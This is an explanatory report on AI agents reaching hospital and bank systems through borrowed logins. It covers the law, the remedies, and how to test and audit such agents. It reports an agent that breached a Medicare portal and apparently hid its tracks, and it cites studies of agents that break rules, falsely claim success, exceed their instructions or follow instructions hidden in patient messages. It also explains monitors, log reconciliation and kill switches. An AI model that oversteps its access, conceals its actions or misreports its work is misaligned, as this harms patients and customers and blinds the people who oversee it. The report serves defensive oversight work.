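
Agents can also leave their permitted route without staff planning it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending breached non-public parts of an Australian Medicare portal. It also appeared to try to conceal its tracks, according to a Cloud Security Alliance note that Bettelheim cites. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

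### Why people use these routes

The pharmacy manager in the example turned to the screen because the interface lacked a function. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health made the same point at a conference in November. Software that operates a screen can sometimes complete more of a job than software that uses a programming interface, so developers choose the screen when the interface can't do what they need.

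Delays in getting approved access can also lead people to use agents outside the structured interfaces. Reporters at the news site STAT found that outside developers and hospital customers had complained of trouble getting access or help from Epic, a large US vendor of health records. Epic's executives answered that the company's open.epic site requires no approval, and that anonymous complaints are hard to address without details. If pharmacists spend five hours a day on renewals, they will spend about 650 hours on them during a six-month approval process, while a computer-use agent with a borrowed password might be running by the afternoon.

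Other developers avoid the official interface because it costs money, or because the data holder refuses them. Banks provide the longest history of both.

### Screen scraping in banking

Since the late 1990s, companies have collected bank data by screen scraping. Suppose Mr. Reyes, who banks in Ohio, wants a budgeting app to track his spending:

1. He gives the app his username and password for the bank's website.
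2. The app passes them to a data aggregator, a company that collects account data from many banks.
3. Several times a day, the aggregator's software signs in as Mr. Reyes, opens his account pages, and copies the balances and transactions.
4. The app sorts the transactions into groceries, rent and so on.

OAuth was meant to replace this kind of password sharing. The aggregator can see Mr. Reyes's mortgage and home address as well as his spending, and may be able to send money. When it signs in from a data center at 3 a.m., the bank's log records the login as his. The method is also fragile. If the bank moves his overdraft limit to where his balance used to be, the app may report the limit as his balance.

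The bank has to handle the traffic too. If a million customers use such apps, and each app opens five pages four times a day, the website serves 20 million extra pages a day, or about 230 a second. A structured interface could supply the same data in fewer, smaller responses. It could also apply the open banking consents that limit an app to the accounts a customer chooses.

American banks are trying to end screen scraping as they build these interfaces. In November 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC Bank told the aggregator Trustly to stop scraping their customers' accounts, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*.

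AI agents are riskier than ordinary scrapers because a scraper copies the same fields every time, while an agent with the same password can decide to transfer money. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the largest US bank would not admit just any outside agent. He cited the danger to both customers and the bank, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). The ban covers moving money and paying bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

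A month later, the bank extended its restrictions to shopping. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks purchases by agents to which users have given their cards. The card networks' own schemes instead give the agent a substitute for the card number.

Other institutions are more open to agents. In *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, Yang contrasts them with JPMorgan and writes that a customer's choice of bank now greatly affects what her agent can do. Some agents can also read account data through an official route. *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant's Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in November the aggregator Plaid began giving the AI assistant Instinct read-only access to US users' accounts. With this access, Instinct could tell Mr. Reyes that his electricity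 bill is due but could not pay it, so he still has a reason to hand over his password if he wants an agent that pays bills.

### Section 1033 and bank fees

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, gives Mr. Reyes a right to his account data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a detailed rule to implement it in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other firms. They must give each customer, and third parties the customer authorises, 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and the customer's account information. They must also provide a separate interface for programs, which must not accept customers' own passwords.

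Nobody is currently enforcing it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The CFPB issues the rule, and trade groups sue the same day |
| August 2025 | The CFPB begins to reconsider it |
| October 29, 2025 | A federal court in Kentucky suspends the compliance dates |
| April 1, 2026 | The first deadline passes without effect |
| August 2026 | The CFPB sends a new proposal to the White House for review |

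The CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page confirms the suspension. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026), describes the result as "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". The text of the new proposal was not public when the White House review began, and the CFPB must invite comments before finalizing it.

In its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB asks about fees, security, privacy and who may act as a customer's "representative" when requesting data. If only a person or firm with a formal duty to the customer counted as a representative, an app that runs an AI agent might have no right to the data, even with the customer's permission.

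Fees have attracted the most attention. The 2024 rule generally prohibited banks from charging for the required access, but banks argue that a secure interface costs money to run. The rule is now suspended, and some banks already charge. CNBC reported in November 2025 that JPMorgan had signed new contracts under which the aggregators that make most of the requests to its systems pay for access. The companies did not publish their prices. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Banking Moves From Data Rights to Data Pricing* (2026) reported that the debate had shifted from control of the data to its price.

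In June, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* reported that the CFPB planned to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. An agent could reach such a limit much sooner than an ordinary app. Suppose the first 100 requests per customer each month are free and each further one costs a cent. A budgeting app that updates once a day makes about 30 requests a month and pays nothing. An agent that checks the balance 20 times a day makes about 600 and pays $5 a month for each customer. Its developer could have it check less often, but might be tempted to go back to having it log in with the customer's password and read the screen, which carries no fee.

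A fee set too high would therefore weaken the control that the interface provides. A modest fee that covers the bank's costs seems reasonable if the bank also offers the functions customers want. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue over the new rule, depending on its fees. *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) predicts that most of the other duties will survive in some form. New York legislators introduced their own open banking bills in March, and the bills were still in committee in June.

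### The dispute over access

System owners have good reasons to refuse an agent that uses a person's login. They can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, automated visits can slow the system for everyone, and the owner may have to compensate a customer for an agent's mistake. In hospitals, an agent's mistakes can also harm patients.

Developers and users answer that people have always been allowed help. If Mr. Reyes may ask his daughter to pay a bill on the bank's website, he sees no reason why he can't ask a program. Patients also have a strong legal claim to their records. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the US government strengthened this claim in November with a rule that gives hospitals 15 days to answer a patient's request and makes transfers to personal health apps free. But the right to a copy of their records doesn't entitle patients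 to operate the hospital's software.

The other complaint is about competition. A company that blocks outside agents on security grounds may sell a rival service, so blocking them also protects its business. The security argument is more convincing if the company applies the same rules to its own agents and offers outsiders another way to get access. Courts have considered the question in two recent cases, under different laws.

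### Real Time v. PointClickCare

PointClickCare hosts health records for nursing homes. Real Time Medical Systems analyses those records for some of the homes, and used bots to log in and collect them. When PointClickCare restricted the bots, Real Time sued under Maryland law for unfair competition and interference with its contracts. It argued that the restrictions were information blocking.

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, prohibits information blocking. The term covers practices by record vendors, data networks and health care providers that are likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless a law requires them or an exception applies. Companies can't sue directly under this part of the Act, so Real Time used it to support its claim under state law.

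In July 2024, a federal court in Maryland ordered PointClickCare to remove certain restrictions while the case continued. PointClickCare had defended its restrictions partly on grounds of security and system performance. An appeals court upheld the order in *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc.* (Fourth Circuit, 2025). The judges found that Real Time was likely to succeed on its unfair competition claim, according to The Sequoia Project's summary of the case. The American Hospital Association and the record vendors' association had supported PointClickCare. The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in April 2025, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *PointClickCare Denied En Banc Hearing to Overturn PI* (2025) reports.

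These rulings concern a temporary order, not a final judgment. *The Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare Casebook*, healthapiguy's running account of the dispute, lists it as still in progress. The decision also doesn't give every bot a right to access data. The nursing homes wanted Real Time to have their data, and their software vendor objected. A hospital that excludes an agent its own staff installed without permission is in a very different position.

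### The HTI-5 rule on automated access

In December 2025, ONC, the US office that regulates health record systems, proposed to state explicitly that the information blocking rules cover automated access. The proposal was part of HTI-5, the rule that later cut ONC's certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* quotes the proposed definitions of "access" and "use", which would have covered automated means "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems". ONC also proposed to narrow the exception for infeasible requests.

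ONC released the final version on October 26, 2026, without either change. It amends the regulations on certification and on a national exchange network, but not the part on information blocking. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC postponed those proposals. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the extra time for consideration.

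Vendors aren't free to block agents despite the postponement. ONC states in its published answers on the existing rules that interference with automation technologies, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could be information blocking. The definition applies regardless of the method of access, but exceptions may apply. The security exception, for example, requires measures that address a specific risk and apply consistently and without discrimination. A hospital that bans all software from using staff logins but offers a registered route has a better case for this exception than a vendor that blocks only its competitor's bots.

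### Amazon v. Perplexity

The second case concerns online shopping, but hospitals and banks could face the same question. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in the text that a browser sends with each request. This identification would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

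Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also complained that automated visits forced it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought the assistant needed Amazon's permission, whether or not the user had given hers. On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It held that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This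 was the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under that act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The case then went back to the district court. The appeals judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them and set no broader principle on agents, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes. Ropes & Gray describe an assistant that depends on the user's direction. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs overnight on its developer's servers and signs in by itself.

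*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. That reading does seem too broad, because it would let a website's owner treat any unwanted helper as a hacker and so use criminal law to enforce its terms of service. But the ruling also means that data holders can't rely on this law to make agents identify themselves. They may still use technical blocks and contracts, and the decision doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone.

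### Comparing the remedies

An organisation that finds an agent on its screens has four main options.

| Remedy | What the organisation regains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Control over agents it recognises | Knowledge of the agents it doesn't |
| Marked agent login | The agent's name in the log, a way to switch it off | Limits as narrow as scopes |
| Recorded virtual desktop | A picture of every step | Automatic refusal of a bad order |
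| Official route | Scopes, server rules and linked logs | Any function the interface omits |

Blocking is right when an agent could do serious harm with a borrowed password, such as emptying an account, but it doesn't remove people's reasons for wanting the agent. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects patients' own agents to arrive soon and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). A hospital can also admit outside agents under conditions.

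The simplest improvement for the pharmacy manager's agent is a marked login. The hospital gives the agent an account called "refill-agent for Dr. Lee" instead of Dr. Lee's password, like the filing agents' accounts in some federal courts. The agent's actions then appear in the log under its own name, and the hospital can disable the account without locking out Dr. Lee. The renewal rule can also apply to the agent's prescriptions if the vendor's software supports it. The account's permissions are less precise than scopes, though, because permission for a screen often covers everything on it, so the agent might see billing details next to the prescription list.

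Patients' agents could also have marked logins. Many hospital websites already offer proxy accounts, which let a parent or carer sign in under their own name. A proxy account for an agent could let it read test results but not cancel appointments, and the patient could close that account without changing their own password.

With a virtual desktop, the agent works on a remote computer that the hospital controls. The hospital can limit which programs and websites the agent opens, keep other passwords off the machine, and record the screen. If each of the 600 daily renewals takes three minutes, this produces 30 hours of recordings a day. At 200 MB an hour, they need about 2.2 TB of storage a year, roughly 300 times as much as the refill agent's AuditEvents. Nobody will watch them all, so the hospital also needs a text log of each click, with the patient's number and the name of the page. The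 recordings are most useful after a complaint, when they can show whether a warning appeared before the agent clicked "sign".

Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time. Such credentials would improve both the marked login and the desktop. A thief or a misdirected agent could do much less with an account that works only from 9 a.m. to 11 a.m., while a pharmacist is on duty.

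### Official routes at Epic and Zocdoc

An official route restores more control than the other remedies, but only if people can do their work through it. Epic plans to support MCP connections in both directions in 2027, so that agents built in its software can use outside tools and outside agents can connect to Epic. According to Deans, developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's online catalogue from March. Epic has not said in which month outside agents will be able to connect, or which clinical or administrative functions those connections will offer.

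The functions Epic makes available matter more than the protocol. "MCP is just an API," Keeler said at the November event, meaning that it would be limited to what the record system makes available. If Epic's incoming connections could read prescriptions but not create them, a hospital like the one in the example would gain almost nothing over its existing FHIR interface. If they could also file a proposed prescription for a pharmacist to approve, the agent would no longer need to work through the screen. Seth Howard, who leads Epic's research and development, argued that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run than software that navigates screens, so hospitals would have a reason to switch.

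Howard also said that patients and health systems, not Epic, decide which applications connect. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," he said. That leaves each hospital to vet agents itself, and a small hospital may have nobody to do it.

Zocdoc, an online service for booking medical appointments, opened an official route for AI agents in October. According to Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, agents must register with the company and obtain the patient's consent before they book or cancel. Agent traffic on the site had already grown nearly 30-fold since July, so the lack of an official route had not kept agents away. Registration lets Zocdoc identify each agent and revoke its access. Consent is harder to verify if the agent reports it, so Zocdoc could text the patient before confirming a cancellation.

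Zocdoc's chief executive called the decision a "contrarian move", but booking appointments is a fairly safe place to start. A patient can usually correct a wrong booking with a phone call, although a cancelled cancer screening might do lasting harm if nobody noticed.

The hospital can use the refill agent before the vendor supports writing through FHIR. The agent can make all 7,200 daily reads through FHIR, under its scopes, and prepare each renewal as a draft outside the record system. Only the 600 writes need another route. Pharmacists could enter them by hand, or a second agent could enter them from a recorded desktop, using a marked login that opens only the prescription screen. The second agent would need only the finished draft, so it would never read the patient's message, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Once the vendor supports writing through FHIR, the hospital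 should close the screen account, because staff under pressure will otherwise keep using it.

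## Testing the controls and reviewing the logs

Once the refill agent works only through FHIR, the hospital relies on scopes, server rules and logs to control it. A wrong setting in any of them can go unnoticed for months. The hospital should therefore test all three before launch, on a copy of the system with invented patients, and again after every change to the connector, the model or the vendor's software.

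### Tests before launch

The tester starts with requests that the server should refuse and sends them directly to the server, using the agent's token. Asking the agent to make these requests is a weaker test, because the model might decline, and the tester wouldn't learn whether the server would have accepted them.

| Test, with a token for patient 12345 | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Read another patient's details | Refused |
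| Open a clinical note | Refused |
| Change an existing prescription | Refused |
| Send a batch with one permitted and one forbidden read | Only the permitted read succeeds |
| Prescribe ten times the old dose | Refused |
| Search the prescriptions of a patient who restricts substance-use records | Buprenorphine withheld |
| Use a token issued for a different server | Refused |

Each test should pair a request that the server should refuse with a similar one that it should accept. If both fail, the cause may be a mistyped address rather than the rule. The tester should also check the database after each refused write, since faulty software can return an error and still save the record.

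To test withdrawal, the tester sends a permitted read request every second, withdraws Dr. Lee's approval, and records when the last read succeeds. If tokens last five minutes, the last successful read should come within five minutes of the withdrawal. Refresh tokens, sub-agents' tokens and patients' consents each need a separate test, because different software may handle them.

The next step is to check the log. If the agent processes 100 test renewals, its 1,300 calls should produce 1,300 entries on the server. Each entry should record the agent, Dr. Lee, the patient, the outcome, and the token and request numbers. Refused requests need entries too. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), if even one required field is missing, an auditor can't decide whether the action complied with the policy. As a simple final check, the tester can give ten entries to a colleague who didn't run the test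 and ask what the agent did.

### What Inferno checks

Inferno is the test software that ONC approves for certifying FHIR interfaces. According to ONC, the current kit, version 8.0.5, tests launches with full and limited access, invalid token requests, the old and new scope formats, filtered scopes, required searches, and whether records fit their profiles. These tests cover part of the table above, and a hospital can download the kit and run it on its own test server. (The public website is only for demonstrations, and nobody should send patient data to it.)

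ONC's list includes no tests of audit entries, consent rules, sensitivity labels or the behavior of AI agents. It also covers some requirements only through inspection or a signed statement. Health Samurai's *Pass Inferno visual inspection and attestation*, a guide for users of its server, sets up one such check with a program that may read only Patient records. For token revocation, the kit accepts the vendor's attestation, and ONC has added a one-hour time limit. A vendor could meet that limit and still be too slow for this hospital, because the refill agent writes about 25 prescriptions an hour if its work is spread evenly over the day.

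### How much a clean test proves

If the tester sends 3,000 forbidden requests and the server refuses them all, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At a failure rate of p, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. When every request is refused, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives approximately the same upper limit.

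If all 7,800 daily calls were of the kind tested, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean almost eight failures a day. To lower the upper limit on that rate to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a server applies a fixed rule, the tester learns no more from sending the same request 3,000 times than from sending it once. The requests therefore have to vary in patient, record type, operation and format, in roughly the proportions that the hospital cares about. Even then, the result applies only to cases like those tested, and an attacker will look for cases that the tests didn't cover.

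In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed set of tests can miss. They built a flight-booking agent with 20 rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before booking. They then trained small language models to pose as customers and make the agent break the rules. The models could see only the conversation. A fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of 5% of the rules, while the trained models exposed violations of 55%. A hospital could use the same method on the test system, training a model to pose as a patient and make the refill agent break its rules.

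### Comparing the log with the records

After launch, the hospital has to check whether the log covers everything the agent does. It can compare the agent's log entries with the record system's own history of changes, checking each against the other. In a hypothetical example, the history for one day shows 640 new prescriptions that answer a renewal request, the log shows 601 from the refill agent, and only 600 appear in both.

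| Mismatch | Number | What staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription without an agent entry | 34 | Pharmacists wrote them by hand |
| Prescription without an agent entry | 5 | The old computer-use agent was still running under Dr. Lee's login |
| Prescription without an agent entry | 1 | The log server was restarting |
| Agent entry without a prescription | 1 | The server logged a success before the database rejected the write |

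Agents wrote 606 of these prescriptions, and the log covers 600 of them, or 99%. Five of the six missing prescriptions came from an agent that nobody knew was still active. The hospital can't tell those five from the pharmacists' 34 without asking the staff, so it has to explain every mismatch, even when the log is 99% complete.

Reads don't change records, so the hospital needs a different comparison for them. A gateway in front of the server can count the agent's requests, and the daily total should equal the number of log entries.

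In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two-way comparison on programming agents. The software that runs such an agent normally writes the only record of what the agent did. Outside that software, the researchers kept a second record of every message to and from the model and every program the agent started. They then removed, changed or added one item in copies of the agents' own records. In the strictest test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

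The comparison also exposed gaps that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program, had left out tool calls that the model made. A hash chain would not have revealed these gaps, because it only detects changes made after a record is written. When the researchers made another program write false records, its hash chain verified all 28 of them. The tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rate may differ for health records.

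### Claims that an auditor can check

Suppose the hospital tells its patients that "a doctor approves every renewal". An auditor can't check this as it stands, because "approves" could mean that Dr. Lee read the prescription or that she switched the agent on in the morning. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October, requires four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

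- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period
- the records needed, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The hospital's claim could be restated as "Every prescription that the refill agent created in December 2026 met version 4 of the renewal policy, according to the authorization server's log, the FHIR server's log and the pharmacy's list of dispensed drugs." The verdict on it is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

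Zhao gives the example of an invented law firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the authorization server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email makes the firm's claim false for the whole month. For another email, the server's log was lost, so the auditor cannot determine whether the email was approved and reports the missing log. The agent's signed log also lists only three emails, while the mail gateway delivered four from its account.

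Contradicting a claim is therefore easier than supporting it. Zhao proves, for a simplified model, that no reliable rule can return "supported" from the agent's own records alone. If the agent leaves out a forbidden action, its records, even when signed, look the same as if the action had never happened. The method has not been tested on real deployments.

The chapter also shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead. It reports a test of a set of five simple rules for finding agents with more permissions than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. The test used F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The rules scored 0.654 overall, but between 0.411 and 0.961 depending on the source. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601 overall, and slightly higher than the rules on two sources. Even the 0.961 is doubtful, because a rule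 based only on the order of the permissions scored a perfect 1 on that source. A hospital that buys an auditing tool should ask for results on configurations like its own, along with the score for flagging everything.

### Why most alarms are false

The hospital also has to look for improper calls among those the server accepted, such as a read of a chart unrelated to a renewal. If 1 call in 10,000 is improper, the refill agent's 7,800 daily calls include an average of 0.78 improper ones, or about five or six a week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of improper calls (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of proper ones (its specificity).

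| | Improper calls | Proper calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 0.78 | 7,799.22 |
| Alarms a day | 0.70 | 78 |

At five minutes each, the alarms take six and a half hours a day to review. There are more than 100 false alarms for each real one, so a reviewer will probably start to dismiss them all.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since it could add at most 0.08 real alarms a day. The hospital needs to reduce the number of proper calls that the detector judges. One way is to judge each renewal as a whole, which leaves 600 decisions a day instead of 7,800. Another is to set aside every call that matches an open renewal request for the same patient. The last row below shows the result if 99% of proper calls and 20% of improper ones match a request.

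| What the detector judges | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 0.70 | 78 | 0.9% |
| Each renewal as a whole | 0.70 | 6 | 10% |
| Only calls that match no open request | 0.56 | 0.8 | 42% |

Actual results would probably be worse than these figures, because the calls that match no request are probably also the ones the detector is most likely to misclassify. Matching also misses attacks in which instructions are hidden in a genuine renewal request, because the resulting calls match that request. Staff should therefore still check a random sample of the matched calls.

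### Studies of hospital access logs

Matching is older than AI agents. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for reasons behind about 4.5 million accesses to patient records at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their software searched the database for a link between the patient and the employee, such as an appointment with that employee or a colleague. It could explain over 94% of the accesses, but that left up to 270,000, far too many to review by hand. The refill agent is easier to check than a hospital's staff because it has only one legitimate reason to open a chart.

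A later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018), examined common warning signs, such as an employee opening a relative's or co-worker's record. In a week with 8 million accesses, five simple clinical reasons explained 16% to 43% of the flagged ones, which means that many of them were part of ordinary care.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides the best evidence that reviewing logs changes behaviour. In the first seven months of 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened records without permission. About half, chosen at random, received a warning email the same night. Of those, 2% opened records without permission again, compared with 40% of the others. Later checks confirmed that all the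 accesses were breaches, but the study doesn't report how many breaches the software missed. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells such monitoring software.

The trial also shows how matching accesses to explanations can miss breaches. Fabbri and LeFevre accepted a user's earlier access to the same record as a possible explanation for a new one. But in the group without emails, 313 of the 326 repeat breaches involved the same patient as the first breach, so accepting that explanation would have excused nearly all of them. A hospital should match the refill agent's calls only to requests that the agent did not create.

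Recent research relies heavily on invented data. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 sessions, 99 of them improper, in which staff at eight providers opened shared records. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of the sessions they flagged were improper. That share depends on the simulation's high rate of misuse, about one session in five. The rules wrongly flagged roughly 4% of proper sessions. At that rate, the refill agent's calls would produce about 340 false alarms a day. Hoang notes that hospitals can seldom share real logs because of privacy and liability. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* also describes tests on real logs as rare.

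### Whether AI reviewers do better

Language models have had mixed results so far in reviewing agents' logs, although they can interpret prompts and notes that fixed rules can't.

The AI judge in *StepShield* (2026) is one of the better ones. It caught 95.4% of the agents that broke their rules and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, whereas a filter based on text patterns wrongly flagged 78%. About 60% of the judge's alarms were real, in a test where 8.1% of the agents had misbehaved. If 1 in 10,000 of the refill agent's calls were improper, a judge with the same error rates would raise about 437 false alarms a day.

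Medical work may be harder for such judges. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an AI judge reviewed 417 invented medical cases for privacy and similar violations. It missed no violations, but between a third and almost half of its alarms were false, partly because it mistook normal professional routines for violations.

AI judges can also miss failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, a small conventional classifier found 72% of these cases, though half of its flags were false alarms. The best AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%, little better than picking runs at random. Newer models may do better.

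*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge was slightly better than the simple rules at detecting excess permissions in the 1,187 configurations. On the configurations that both assessed, the judge had an F1 of 0.695, compared with 0.648 for the rules.

Dai and colleagues asked AI models and people to spot the altered records without the outside copy. The most reliable model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. A panel of people detected 37%. A mechanical comparison with a second record did far better than any of these, so a hospital should rely on that to check whether the log is complete. An AI reviewer is more useful afterwards, for sorting the calls that staff can't explain.

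### Why a human approver may add little

A hospital could try to avoid these problems by having a person approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this approach, in which users of Anthropic's programming agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

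Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a pharmacist who is legally responsible for a prescription may take more care. But the decline over a session should concern anyone who has to approve 600 renewals a day. If six of the 600 were dangerous, a pharmacist who caught 13.6% of them would stop an average of fewer than one a day, after five hours of work.

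Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier also makes mistakes. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's explanations don't lead it to approve an action. A hospital that copied this design would need another safeguard, because the patient's message may itself contain the attack. It could give the classifier the coded renewal request instead of the message.

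Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of single actions. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, the finding supports asking people for fewer, larger decisions, such as those on the 60 renewals a day that fail the renewal rule.

The hospital can test its pharmacists in the same way. It could add one invented dangerous renewal to every 50 they review, make sure the server can never send the invented ones to the pharmacy, and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they catch few, the hospital should give them fewer renewals to review or add another server rule, and should not count their approval as a safeguard until the results improve.

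### Who reviews the log, and how fast the agent stops

HIPAA requires hospitals to "regularly review records of information system activity", but the passage quoted in Bluesight's *Illuminating a black box in healthcare* sets no interval. A privacy office usually does this review. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines staff data with access logs to find employees who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or well-known people. An AI agent has no such personal connections, so the office needs different checks for it, and a pharmacist to judge the prescriptions. The team that runs the agent should help explain mismatches but shouldn't be the only one to review them.

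A review that stops too soon can miss other violations. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes an emergency room employee who sold patients' information from late 2009 to mid-2011. The hospital dismissed him for looking at the record of a physician who had been shot in its parking garage, but didn't discover the sales because it never checked what else he had opened. If the refill agent makes one improper call, staff should examine everything else it did with the same prompt and model.

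The harm the agent does before staff stop it depends mostly on how soon someone notices the problem. If staff review the log once a week, the agent can write 4,200 prescriptions between reviews. Once staff decide to stop it, a block at the enforcement point takes effect almost immediately.

Anthropic's programming agent has to stop and ask a person after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The hospital's server could similarly suspend the refill agent automatically after three refused requests in a row, since an agent that works properly should rarely be refused. Staff still need a kill switch for mistakes within the agent's permissions, because the server wouldn't refuse those requests.

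The hospital should practise switching the agent off, including at night, and measure the time from the first alarm to the last call the server accepts from the agent. Staff should also practise taking over the agent's work. If the agent handles 25 renewals an hour and each would take a pharmacist five minutes, two pharmacists would have to take over. If they aren't available, whoever is on duty may hesitate to switch the agent off.
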